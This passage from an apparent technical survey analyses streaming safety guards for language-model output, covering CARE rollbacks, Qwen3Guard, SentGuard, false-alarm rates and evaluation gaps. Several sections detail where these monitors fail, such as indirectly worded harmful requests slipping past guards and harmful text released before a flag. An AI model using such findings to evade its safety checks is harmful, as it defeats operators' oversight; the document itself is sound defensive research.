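An operator can do more to fix each flagged response by allowing more retries or deleting more text each time. Hu and colleagues compared the two options, using introspection as the intervention. When they kept the buffer at 20 tokens and raised the maximum number of retries from 1 to 28, the harmful rate levelled off at about 4.5%. When they allowed only one retry and raised the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens, the rate fell to about 1% and was still falling at 60 tokens.

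The remaining 4.5% are responses that the guard itself flags once they are complete. The guard and the judge were the same classifier, so disagreement between them cannot explain the plateau. Responses that the guard consistently misses would normally be the likely explanation, but they are not counted as harmful here.

The most likely cause is harmful text that had already left the buffer. The guard judges the whole response, but a rollback deletes only the part the user hasn't seen. For example, a user may have already seen the first half of a set of dangerous instructions when the guard first flags the response. Even if CARE replaces the last 20 tokens with harmless text, the guard may still flag the response because of what came before, and all 28 retries can fail in the same way.

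Such late flags are more likely because the classifier's instructions tell it to ignore vague or very short instances of harmful behaviour. It may pass the opening lines of a harmful answer and flag the text only after more harmful content has accumulated. A 20-token buffer holds about one sentence, so a 60-token buffer gives CARE a better chance of deleting the passage where the harmful content began.

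This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not test it in isolation, because a larger buffer also changes two other things. It gives the model more room for self-criticism, which at 20 tokens CARE will often cut off before the model has said what it should do instead. It also makes checks less frequent, with one every 30 tokens instead of one every 10, but less frequent checks should make results worse if they have any effect, so they cannot explain the improvement. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the failed responses already had harmful text on the user's screen at the first flag, which would help settle the question.

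The size of the improvement also needs confirmation. The main experiment, with a 40-token buffer and five attempts, ended with a harm rate of 4.53%. If the two experiments are comparable, extending the buffer to 60 tokens cut the remaining harm by over three quarters, even with one attempt instead of five.

Later systems try to choose the rollback point more carefully. *RBCBF* treats a harmful response as the result of risk that builds up over the text, and uses this to decide how far to roll back. *C-SafeGen* (2026) divides a response into claims and checks each one. It rolls back unless the guard scores the permitted categories higher than the forbidden ones by a set margin, so text that only narrowly passes can also be rewritten.

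### What wait tokens measure

Hu and colleagues express delay in wait tokens, the number of tokens that the model has to generate while the user waits. The user first waits for the buffer to fill and then for another full buffer after each rollback. With *r* rollbacks, the wait is

*w* = *b*(1 + *r*)

and the published figure is the average over all responses. An average of 57.06 with a 40-token buffer therefore means 0.43 rollbacks per response. Plain resampling has the highest figure in the table because its new drafts fail most often, which leads to more rollbacks. The average also hides how unevenly the delay falls. Most users wait for 40 tokens, while a user whose response goes through five rollbacks waits for 240.

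Wait tokens have the advantage of not depending on hardware or code quality, but they leave out most of the computing time the safety system uses. The guard in these experiments had almost twice as many parameters as the model it was checking. For a 500-token answer with no flags, it would run 25 times and read a longer text each time. To save memory, the team kept the guard off the graphics processor between checks and reloaded it for each one, and this loading time is not included in wait tokens either.

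This most affects comparisons between the interventions. Introspection scores 57.06 and reward-guided decoding 61.06, a difference of 7%. Yet reward-guided decoding needs ten guard scores for each new token, or 400 for every 40-token buffer it rewrites, while introspection needs the model to write one short self-criticism. Contrastive decoding runs a second 7-billion-parameter model alongside the first. The three would probably differ much more if they were measured in seconds. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes replacing CARE's guard with a streaming one, partly to reduce the overhead of the checks.

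The largest buffer's average wait of 120 tokens is also hard to compare with the others. A 60-token buffer with at most one retry averages 120 only if every response counted had a rollback. Most of the model's responses were safe to begin with, so the average probably covers only those the guard flagged. The average over all responses would then be much closer to 60, and the larger buffer would be a better choice than the published comparison suggests.

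### Intervening once and then not checking again

To reduce the number of guard runs, Hu and colleagues also tested a variant that intervenes only once. The guard checks the response as usual until its first flag. CARE then rolls back, applies the intervention to the rest of the response, and doesn't run the guard again. They tested this variant with contrastive decoding at five strengths.

| Strength (*α*) | Harmful, repeated checks | Harmful, one intervention | Quality, repeated checks | Quality, one intervention |
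|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.06% | 10.72% | 58.34 | 57.44 |
| 0.25 | 9.76% | 10.72% | 56.93 | 57.31 |
| 0.5 | 9.17% | 9.53% | 57.70 | 57.78 |
| 0.75 | 7.32% | 9.57% | 54.53 | 51.02 |
| 1 | 4.57% | 3.54% | 49.63 | 45.41 |

The variant's average wait was just under 40 tokens at every strength, compared with 58 to 66 for repeated checking. This makes sense if the system shows the new text to the user immediately after the rollback, since there are no further checks to wait for.

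At full strength, the variant with one lasting intervention was safer than repeated checking. With repeated checks, the model goes back to writing normally once the guard approves the new buffer. It may then drift into harmful text again, which the guard has to catch before the attempts run out. The lasting intervention keeps the model from ever going back to writing normally, so safety no longer depends on the guard's later verdicts. At lower strengths, the intervention was too weak to make up for the missing checks.

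At full strength, repeated checking produced 138 harmful responses on a test set of 3,021 questions, compared with 107 for the alternative. It did worse even though the scoring favored it, since the model that marked the final responses had also checked the repairs. But this result rests on one setting, and at a strength of 0.75 repeated checking did better by a wider margin, with 221 harmful responses against 289. BeaverTails also repeats many questions, with 7,774 different ones among the 30,207 question-and-answer pairs in its smaller release, so the number of independent cases is probably well below 3,021.

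The lower quality may also explain the variant's result. Both designs generate unflagged responses the same way, so the whole drop from 49.63 to 45.41 comes from the flagged ones. The variant generates everything after the rollback with full-strength contrastive decoding, which reduced quality almost to zero when used on entire responses. The classifier does not count vague text as harmful, so some of these responses may have passed because they no longer made much sense, and a refusal would have been just as safe and easier to read.

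At best, the variant removes only the need for the guard to judge the repaired text correctly. Both designs still depend on the guard to flag the original text.

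## Qwen3Guard and the cost of checking during generation

CARE's original guard reads the whole response again at each check, and the reading adds up quickly. If a response is 1,000 tokens long and the guard checks it every 20 tokens, the system calls the guard 50 times. The first call covers 20 tokens, the next 40, and the last all 1,000, which makes 25,500 tokens in total. For a response of *T* tokens with a check every *n* tokens, the total is

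*T*²/(2*n*) + *T*/2

The number of tokens the guard processes grows roughly with the square of the response's length, so a response twice as long requires about four times as many. Checking after every token of the 1,000-token response would bring the total to 500,500 tokens. The guard also reprocesses the user's prompt and its own instructions at every call. If these take up 500 tokens, 50 calls add another 25,000 tokens.

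Most of this work is repetition, which the software can avoid by storing the intermediate results the guard computes for each token and continuing from them on the next call. The guard then processes each token of the response once, or about 1,000 in all, however often it gives a verdict. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a conventional guard took nearly 500 milliseconds to process a response of 10,000 tokens, while a check that reused the main model's stored results took about 25 milliseconds at any length.

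### Computation and delay

The operator's hardware costs depend on the amount of computation, but users notice only delays. A guard that runs alongside the main model can use a lot of computation without causing any.

The delay before the first visible word depends mainly on how much text the system holds back. If the main model generates 40 tokens per second, CARE's 40-token buffer takes one second to fill, and the user then also waits for the guard to check the text. After a flag, a block ends the response at once, whereas each CARE rollback makes the user wait for another 40 tokens.

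A single speed figure can mix up these costs. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that its streaming guard needs 0.37 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 responses at once on one H100 processor. That is the computation time averaged over the 64 responses. The guard takes 23.7 milliseconds to process one token from each of them, and every response waits that long for its verdict. At one token per step, the guard can keep up with a main model that writes about 42 tokens per second. With a faster model, it would have to read several tokens per step or fall behind.

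Classifiers that reuse the main model's internal signals avoid most of the reading that a separate guard has to do, and the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) puts the overhead of one such design at under 0.5%. However, an operator who rents a model from another company can't access those signals, but can still use a separate guard because it needs only the text.

### How the streaming version of Qwen3Guard works

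Qwen3Guard comes in a generative and a streaming version, each in three sizes: 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The generative version reads a conversation and written instructions, then writes a safety label and the categories of harm. To use it during generation, a system has to keep resubmitting the growing response and wait each time for the guard to write its label.

Instead of generating text, the streaming version uses two small classifiers that the Qwen team attached to the last layer of a Qwen3 language model. One classifies the user's prompt once, at its final token, and the other classifies the response at every token. As each token arrives, the language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers without reprocessing earlier tokens, and the classifier converts that list into probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" and for each category of harm.

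To compare the two versions, the team simulated a system that reran the generative guard on the whole response after every 32 tokens. The streaming version's running time grew roughly linearly with the length of the response, while the generative version's grew much faster. Rerunning the guard on the whole response is the most wasteful way to use it. If an operator stored the results for the conversation so far and processed only the instructions that come after it, the gap would probably be smaller, though the guard would still have to write a new label at every check.

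Training the streaming version required a label for every token, but the Qwen team's data had labels only for whole responses. The team located the start of the harm in two steps. Several language models continued the text from each point in an unsafe response, and generative Qwen3Guard judged the results. If it rated at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial, the much larger Qwen3-235B judged the text up to that point, with instructions not to guess what would follow. The team treated the first token that failed both tests as the start of the harm. It gave that token and all later ones the response's label and labeled the earlier ones safe.

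The locked-car question shows why the second test is needed. After the words "Without a key, you will need", most continuations may explain how to defeat the lock, but a thief has not yet learned anything. A guard trained on the continuations alone would learn to stop the response there, even when the next words would have been "to call a locksmith".

With this method, the streaming guard also learns to miss any kind of harm that the generative guard tends to miss, because the training labels mark the start of that harm too late or not at all. Running both guards together would therefore probably add less protection than running two unrelated guards.

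### What the streaming version gives up

Across seven sets of English responses, the 8-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 83.9 in its generative version and 81.1 in its streaming version. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 83.7 and 81.8. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on three sets of responses and found similar losses of 1.0 to 2.9 points.

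The Qwen team attributes the loss partly to the streaming version classifying text before it is complete. Incomplete text cannot explain the whole loss, because both versions receive the whole prompt before classifying it, and the smallest model's score on multilingual prompts still fell from 74.8 to 64.4. Replacing a written verdict with a small classifier also seems to lower scores.

F1 measures whether the guard flagged a response at all, not when. To test the timing, people marked the first harmful sentence in 813 responses, and the streaming guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. The guard did worse on 569 examples that included the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is long and loosely structured, detecting the harm within 128 tokens in only about two-thirds of them. A 40-token buffer would often have released the start of the harmful passage before the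 guard flagged it.

Fang and colleagues found a different timing problem, in which Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming model often flagged a response well before any harmful text had appeared. They had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses and compared it with the point where each guard intervened. They thought the model was reacting to individual keywords. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival guard, but Lenin and colleagues found the same fault in an early version of their own guard.

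The test used 332 pairs of responses. Each pair answered the same prompt, but one response stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The early guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged the safe one alone. In the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Its flags depended mostly on the prompt. Nearly 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so training rarely required it to use the rest of the response.

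Such a guard can score well on ordinary tests and still add little to a prompt filter, because both will miss harmful responses to innocent-looking prompts. Lenin and colleagues reduced this fault by training on more matched pairs, but doing so lowered scores on standard tests. In one round of experiments, the version trained only on such pairs caught 72.6% of the responses that turned harmful partway, while the blend of old and new training that they preferred caught 47.6%. The pairs-only version averaged an F1 of 76.3 on standard tests, against 81.0 for the blend, so a team choosing by F1 alone would pick the guard with worse timing.

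### Qwen3Guard inside CARE

To test the streaming guard, the Qwen team replaced CARE's original guard with it. The main model was Qwen3-4B, the guard had 4 billion parameters, and the buffer and retry limit were the same as in CARE's main experiment. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, and Qwen3-235B and WildGuard judged the safety of the finished responses.

| Setting | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Quality | Wait tokens |
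|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, no CARE | 47.5% | 64.7% | 50.0 | – |
| Without reasoning, with CARE | 85.7% | 95.7% | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| With reasoning, no CARE | 43.8% | 59.0% | 58.1 | – |
| With reasoning, with CARE | 72.0% | 88.9% | 67.8 | 101.0 |

Unlike in CARE's original experiment, the judges are separate from the guard, so they can still flag harmful responses that the guard misses. Without reasoning, CARE removed 73% of the unsafe responses as judged by Qwen3-235B and 88% as judged by WildGuard. With reasoning, it removed 50% and 73%, respectively. The remaining failures include both missed detections and unsuccessful rewrites, which the published results do not separate.

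Without reasoning, 14.3% of responses remained unsafe according to Qwen3-235B and 4.3% according to WildGuard. Neither figure is clearly correct. Qwen3-235B is not fully independent of the guard, because an earlier release of the same model helped label the guard's training data. If both miss the same unsafe responses, even the higher figure is too low.

Quality rose in both settings, although it fell in CARE's original experiment. Qwen3-235B scored both quality and safety. If it scored quality on the same harmful prompts, the higher scores may only reflect that the answers were safer. The result therefore doesn't show that rewriting improves ordinary answers.

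If the Qwen team counted the first buffer in wait tokens, as CARE does, the averages correspond to 0.75 rollbacks per response without reasoning and about 1.5 with it. Reasoning makes the output longer, which gives the guard more text to flag. At 40 tokens per second, the average wait would be 1.8 seconds without reasoning and 2.5 seconds with it. These figures come from a test full of harmful prompts, and a typical user would rarely wait for more than the first buffer.

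The Qwen team did not run CARE's original guard on the same model, so the test cannot show whether the new guard made CARE safer or only made it use less compute. For comparison, the same report includes a method that needs no checks during generation. The team retrained Qwen3-4B with rewards for responses that generative Qwen3Guard rated safe and another model rated helpful. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% of the retrained model's responses safe, and WildGuard rated 98.1% safe. With reasoning, the figures were 83.4% and 97.4%.

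Retraining thus did better than CARE on all four measures, and users would not have to wait for a buffer. The training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, which probably helped. The retrained model did slightly worse on some tests of knowledge and mathematics. Retraining also still depends on a guard, because the model learned to avoid only what the guard flagged.

### SentGuard: checking one piece while the model writes the next

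SentGuard, a generative guard with 4 billion parameters, checks text while the main model keeps writing, so most of the checking time adds no delay. The pieces it checks average only about 10 tokens and are often shorter than a sentence, because the software that Yu and colleagues use also splits the text at commas.

They estimated the delay by replaying responses at several writing speeds. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and one guard call took 36 milliseconds. If the main model stopped for every check, the guard would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds to the response. When the check runs in parallel, the main model has to wait only if the guard is slower than the writing:

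added delay = (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *t*) + *D*

Here *M* is the number of pieces, *D* is the time for one guard call and *t* is the time the main model takes to write one piece. The final *D* is the time to check the last piece, when the main model has nothing left to write. At 160 tokens per second, a piece takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so the guard finishes checking each piece before the next one is written and adds only the last 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the guard falls slightly behind on each piece, and the total added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The guard can keep up until the main model reaches about 280 tokens per second.

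These delays are for the complete response. The first word appears only after the first piece has been generated and checked, which takes about 0.29 seconds at 40 tokens per second, compared with a little over a second for a 40-token buffer. The simulation assumes that each call takes the average 36 milliseconds, but calls may have to queue on a busy server.

Running the checks in parallel hides the delay but does not reduce the computation. If SentGuard rereads the response each time, it processes 1,360 tokens to check a 160-token response and 50,500 to check a 1,000-token response.

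Yu and colleagues also count the tokens the main model avoids writing when the guard stops an unsafe response. The average saving ranged from 64 tokens on BeaverTails to 451 on WildGuardTest, where unsafe responses are much longer. In ordinary traffic, this saving is tiny compared with the guard's own processing. If 1,000 of a million responses are harmful and the guard saves 451 tokens on each, the main model writes about 450,000 fewer tokens. If each response has 160 tokens and the guard starts over at each check, the guard processes 1.36 billion tokens. With stored results, it would still process at least 160 million. Early stopping is worthwhile because it protects users, but it will not save enough computation to offset running the guard.

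Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two pieces and flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. The 90.5% figure counts pieces from the start of the response, not from the start of the harm. A guard that guesses from the prompt would score well on this measure, so a high score could reflect either early detection or the premature flags that Fang and colleagues describe.

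### False alarms add up over repeated checks

If each check independently has a 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless response, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4.9% over 50 checks (1 − 0.999^50) and 63% over 1,000 checks, one per token.

Neighbouring checks cover almost the same text, so their errors tend to coincide, and the real figure will usually be lower than the one that assumes independent errors. Over 50 checks, the real figure cannot exceed 50 × 0.1% = 5%, however the errors are correlated, so the independent figure is close to the worst case.

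The false-positive rate per check may be higher than tests on complete responses suggest, because unfinished text is harder to judge. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete responses. It flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it judged each one once, at the end, and 36.8% when it judged every partial response. A classifier of the same size that they trained to judge partial text flagged 2.3%.

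Yu and colleagues found a similar effect with Qwen3Guard. On StreamSafe, their own test set of responses with reasoning, the generative 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 95.3 on complete responses. When it checked every piece, it flagged 45.4% of the safe responses at some point, compared with 12.6% for the streaming version. The streaming version also had fewer false alarms on the other four test sets, but it was often slower to catch harmful text. On WildGuardTest, it flagged 52.8% of unsafe responses within two pieces, while the generative version flagged 71.5%. The two-point loss in F1 is therefore little help in deciding which version is better for checking text during generation.

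### Rules that wait for more evidence

The simplest way to limit false alarms is to require several flags in a row. Qwen3Guard's streaming version counts a response as unsafe only when it flags two consecutive tokens. If errors were independent, this would cut the chance of a false alarm over 1,000 tokens from 63% to about 0.1%.

The benefit is much smaller when errors cluster. Suppose the guard still wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens, but each false flag has a 50% chance of continuing to the next token. About 39% of harmless 1,000-token responses would then contain at least one false flag, and 22% would contain at least two in a row. A guard that misunderstands a word or topic can easily misjudge several neighbouring tokens, so clustering is likely.

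Waiting for a second flag exposes the user to one more token if the guard checks every token, but to 20 more if it checks every 20. A rule that requires a long run of flags can also miss very short answers. If someone asks whether to stop taking an essential medicine, a harmful answer may be just "Yes". Lenin and colleagues point out that this weakness hardly affects F1 because such short answers are rare in test sets.

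Their English guard therefore stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70. Their multilingual guard requires three consecutive tokens to score at least 0.675, so it cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens.

Li and colleagues count flagged tokens across the whole response, adjacent or not. As they raised the required number towards 10, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses caught fell from about 99% to 91%. A fixed count works less well for long responses because isolated errors accumulate. With a 0.1% error rate per token and a limit of three flags, about 8% of harmless 1,000-token responses and about 88% of harmless 5,000-token responses would reach the limit if errors were independent.

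An operator can avoid assumptions about independence by setting the threshold on whole responses. The method in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* runs the guard on a collection of responses known to be safe and records which ones the guard flags at any point. The operator then chooses the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of flagged responses below a target, with a small correction for the size of the collection. With this correction, a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 safe responses. The guarantee holds on average, and only if real traffic resembles the collection.

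Each additional check can add false alarms but can't remove any, so an operator who checks more often and keeps the same false-alarm target needs a stricter threshold for flagging text. That lets more harmful text through, and the size of the increase depends on the guard. In the paper's test on conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, Llama Guard with this method caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe ones.

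### Choosing the interval

The table shows how the interval between checks affects a 1,000-token response, assuming that the guard rereads everything at each check and has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time.

| Tokens between checks | Guard calls | Tokens processed | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 63% |
| 10 | 100 | 50,500 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 50 | 25,500 | 4.9% |
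| 50 | 20 | 10,500 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 5,500 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A longer interval improves every figure in the table but lets more harmful text through between checks. If the system shows text immediately, a user can see up to one interval of harmful text before the guard checks it, and about half an interval on average. Twenty tokens are roughly 15 English words, enough to name a chemical and a dose. A hundred tokens can hold several steps of a procedure.

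The amount of harmful text written before the system intervenes depends on the guard's speed and the number of flags required, as well as the interval between checks. Suppose the main model writes 80 tokens per second, the guard checks every 20 tokens, each call takes 0.1 seconds, and the system waits for two consecutive flags. If the harm begins just after a check, the first flag can come 20 tokens later and the second after another 20. The model writes 8 more tokens while the guard finishes its second call. By then the model has written 48 tokens of harmful text, and a 40-token buffer has already released some of them. The total is higher if the guard needs more context to recognise the harm.

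To keep all of this text from the user, the buffer has to cover the interval, the wait for confirmation and the guard's running time together. A buffer of 48 tokens would delay the first word by 0.6 seconds in this example. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for operators who cannot accept any exposure to the most severe harms, because even when their guard catches a response, the model has already generated some harmful tokens.

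When a guard reuses stored results, checking every token takes little more computation than checking every twentieth, so the operator can check every token and control false alarms with the threshold and the confirmation rule. A generative guard that has to write a label each time works better when it checks less often, preferably at the ends of sentences, where the text is easier to judge.

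## Public guard models tested on unfamiliar material

An operator's logs don't show how many harmful responses the guard scored as safe at every check. Reviewers can count false alarms by reading the flagged responses, but the harmful responses the guard missed are mixed in with harmless ones that nobody reads. Most operators therefore estimate the miss rate from human-labelled test sets and assume that the guard does about as well on real traffic. Tests of downloadable guards from 2025 and 2026 give good reasons to doubt that assumption.

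### Published prompts and newly written ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guards on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 that Young wrote for the test. Each guard judged each prompt once. Young reports separate results on the published and new prompts for nine of the guards, and all nine judged a smaller share of the new prompts correctly.

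| Guard | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Gap in points | Harmful caught, published (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
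| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |

The accuracy gaps partly reflect the mix of prompts. About 500 of the published prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are. A guard that flags almost nothing gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy drops on the new set even if it is equally bad at recognising harm in both. The last two columns are corrected for this, on the assumption that each guard was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates for the new prompts could be off by up to about seven points.

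After the correction, the gap for Llama Guard 3 8B nearly disappears, because the model caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Qwen3Guard's gap grows slightly, to 61 points. A model with a small gap can still perform poorly. Granite Guardian 3.2 has the smallest gap, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts and flagged a third of the harmless ones.

With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about ±8.2 points, so chance could explain Granite Guardian 3.2's gap but not Qwen3Guard's.

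The cause of the drop is less clear. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the published prompts, but acknowledges that the test cannot prove it. The new prompts were also meant to be difficult, so guards might have done badly on them even if the prompts had been public for years. Some of the labels are questionable too. The prompts that a guard was supposed to block include a customer's plea for a refund after the return period and a question about how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. Many safety policies would allow both, but the test counted each as a miss if a guard allowed it.

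A guard's accuracy can also depend on the instructions that come with each prompt. When Young changed them, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's changed by one point. Nemotron answered the prompt as a chatbot would, without giving a verdict, in 13.6% of its outputs, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. A pipeline that treats these outputs as passes will miss more harmful prompts.

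### Misses on requests that the main model would answer

Young tested guards in isolation, but *m* in the formula for the residual harmful rate covers only the harmful responses that the main model gives. Karne (2026) came closer to measuring *m* in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three published collections and used a language model to write three versions of each, which differed in how openly they asked for the same thing. Two people checked a sample of 100 and judged that the request had stayed the same in at least 97. Karne sent each version eight times to the main model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the bluntest versions, 71 of the plain ones and 340 of the most indirect.

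Each guard had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are the results for the most indirect versions:

| Guard | AUROC | Flagged, among requests the model refused | Flagged, among requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |

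AUROC is the probability that a guard gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. WildGuard had a high AUROC, 0.96, but missed more than half of the harmful requests that the model went on to answer. Both can be true because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag far more harmless prompts than an operator could accept.

Qwen3Guard would have missed only about 1% of requests in a test that used just the bluntest versions, but it missed 74% of the indirect requests that the main model answered. Both the guard and the main model seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so the guard mostly catches requests that the main model would have refused anyway. Karne found support for this by shifting Qwen3Guard's internal activations towards those it has for blunt wording, without changing the text. Adding half the average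 difference between the activations for the two wordings raised the share of answered indirect requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 91%.

The guards in this experiment read only prompts. A guard that also read the responses might catch many of these cases. The pattern held with a second main model, Qwen3-32B, although gpt-oss-safeguard did about equally well on the most indirect versions of refused and answered requests.

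Training can close much of this gap, but it can also increase false alarms. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of 450 of the requests, along with harmless requests in the same three styles. On requests kept out of the training, the retrained guard caught 89% of the indirect ones that the model answered, up from 24%. Its false alarm rate on XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

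A more common remedy for false alarms made the misses much worse. Karne trained another copy on the harmful requests in their original wording plus 1,350 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench, and it caught only 3.5%. The added prompts were all labelled safe and mostly indirect in style, so the guard apparently learned to classify indirect wording as safe.

### PGuard across subjects and languages

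*PGuard* compares Alibaba's classifier, which reads the main model's internal signals, with other guards on more than 30 test sets. Alibaba ran the comparison itself, but the results for the other guards still show how much a guard's score can change with the subject.

The comparison uses twelve sets of prompts for dangerous science and computer security. Some come from WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Others come from SOSBench, which contains hazardous requests in several sciences. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its last row shows the PGuard variant with the best average.

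| Guard | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cyber | SOSBench biology | SOSBench chemistry | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, generative | 0.085 | 0.463 | 0.156 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 0.036 | 0.241 | 0.070 | 0.884 | 0.859 | 0.631 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.111 | 0.341 | 0.207 | 0.929 | 0.839 | 0.689 |
| PGuard with Qwen3.5-9B | 0.546 | 0.752 | 0.583 | 0.907 | 0.890 | 0.833 |

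If every item in the two biology sets counts as harmful, generative Qwen3Guard caught about 4% of the WMDP questions and 91% of the other set. Neither figure alone establishes the guard's miss rate for biology. WMDP questions read like exam questions, and letting them through may be a reasonable policy because biology students ask similar things. An operator who wants to keep such knowledge from users would need a different guard, but could not tell that from the average of 0.738.

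Guards with similar average scores can also differ widely on multilingual prompts. On the six main sets of text prompts, WildGuard and generative Qwen3Guard had nearly the same average F1, 0.810 and 0.814. On PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages, WildGuard scored 0.726 and Qwen3Guard 0.865. On the prompts of RTP-LX, which covers 12 languages, they scored 0.589 and 0.877. PGuard's best variants scored 0.835 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.847 on RTP-LX, below Qwen3Guard on both. These scores are averages across languages, and a good average over 17 languages can include one in which the guard hardly works.

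False alarms vary just as much. In strict mode, generative Qwen3Guard flagged 0.43% of the prompts in Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and 13.0% of those in WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. *PGuard* treats both sets as harmless, though some of the WildChat prompts probably should have been flagged.

*PGuard* also reports how early the classifier flags unsafe responses. Of those it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of the text and 92.3% within the first 20%. These percentages exclude the unsafe responses it missed. Out of 1,000 unsafe responses, a guard that detects 950 and flags 86.3% of those within the first 10% of the text catches about 820 early and misses 50. A guard that detects only 600 can have the same 86.3%, but it catches about 518 early and misses 400. Missing more of the responses that turn harmful late would even raise the percentage, because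 fewer late detections would be counted.

The 10% is also a share of the whole response and doesn't show where the harm begins. As with SentGuard's early flags, some of these flags may be reactions to the prompt.

### Why test scores can mislead

Test prompts often resemble a guard's training data, because testers draw on the same public collections that developers train guards on, or on others made in the same way. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a public detector of prompt injection, reached a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. The score could also mean that the set was easy, but either way it is a poor predictor of performance on new prompts.

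The tests of Llama Guard and of Qwen3Guard's two modes showed that definitions of harm matter too. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guards in eight domains, each with its own written safety policies. Different guards did well in different domains, and a guard that did well in one part of a domain tended to do well in the rest of it. An operator can therefore learn more from a small test in its own domain than from a guard's average score across all eight.

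Labels can also be wrong, which can push scores in either direction. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews 1,420 apparent failures of its guard and attributes a substantial share of such failures to disagreements over labelling. That is plausible, but a review limited to failures can only raise the score. If a harmful item is labelled "safe" and the guard passes it, the test counts a success and the review does not include it.

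Finally, a single score can hide the misses. The formula for F1 uses precision *P* (the share of correct flags) and recall *r* (one minus the miss rate):

F1 = 2*Pr* / (*P* + *r*)

Guards with the same F1 can miss very different numbers of harmful responses. A guard with 95% precision and 75% recall has an F1 of 0.84, as does one with 75% precision and 95% recall, but out of 1,000 harmful responses, the first misses 250 and the second misses 50. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 had an accuracy of 76% and an F1 of 0.644 on five sets of responses. Its recall was 52.5%, so it missed nearly half of the harmful responses.

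F1 also changes with the share of harmful items in the test. A guard with a 5% miss rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate has an F1 of 0.97 if half of the items are harmful and 0.27 if one in a thousand is. The miss rate and false alarm rate don't depend on that share, but too few comparisons publish them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), from the developer of a competing guard, reports both. In its tests, Llama Guard 4 missed 16% of the harmful items in one set of requests and had a false alarm rate of 24%. On a set of responses, it missed 69% and had a false alarm rate of 5%.

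### Whether a guard's confidence can be trusted

If a guard's scores were reliable probabilities, an operator could estimate the number of harmful responses it missed, without any labels, by adding up the probability of "unsafe" over all the responses it passed. For 10,000 passed responses with an average probability of 0.1%, the expected number of misses would be 10.

This works only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

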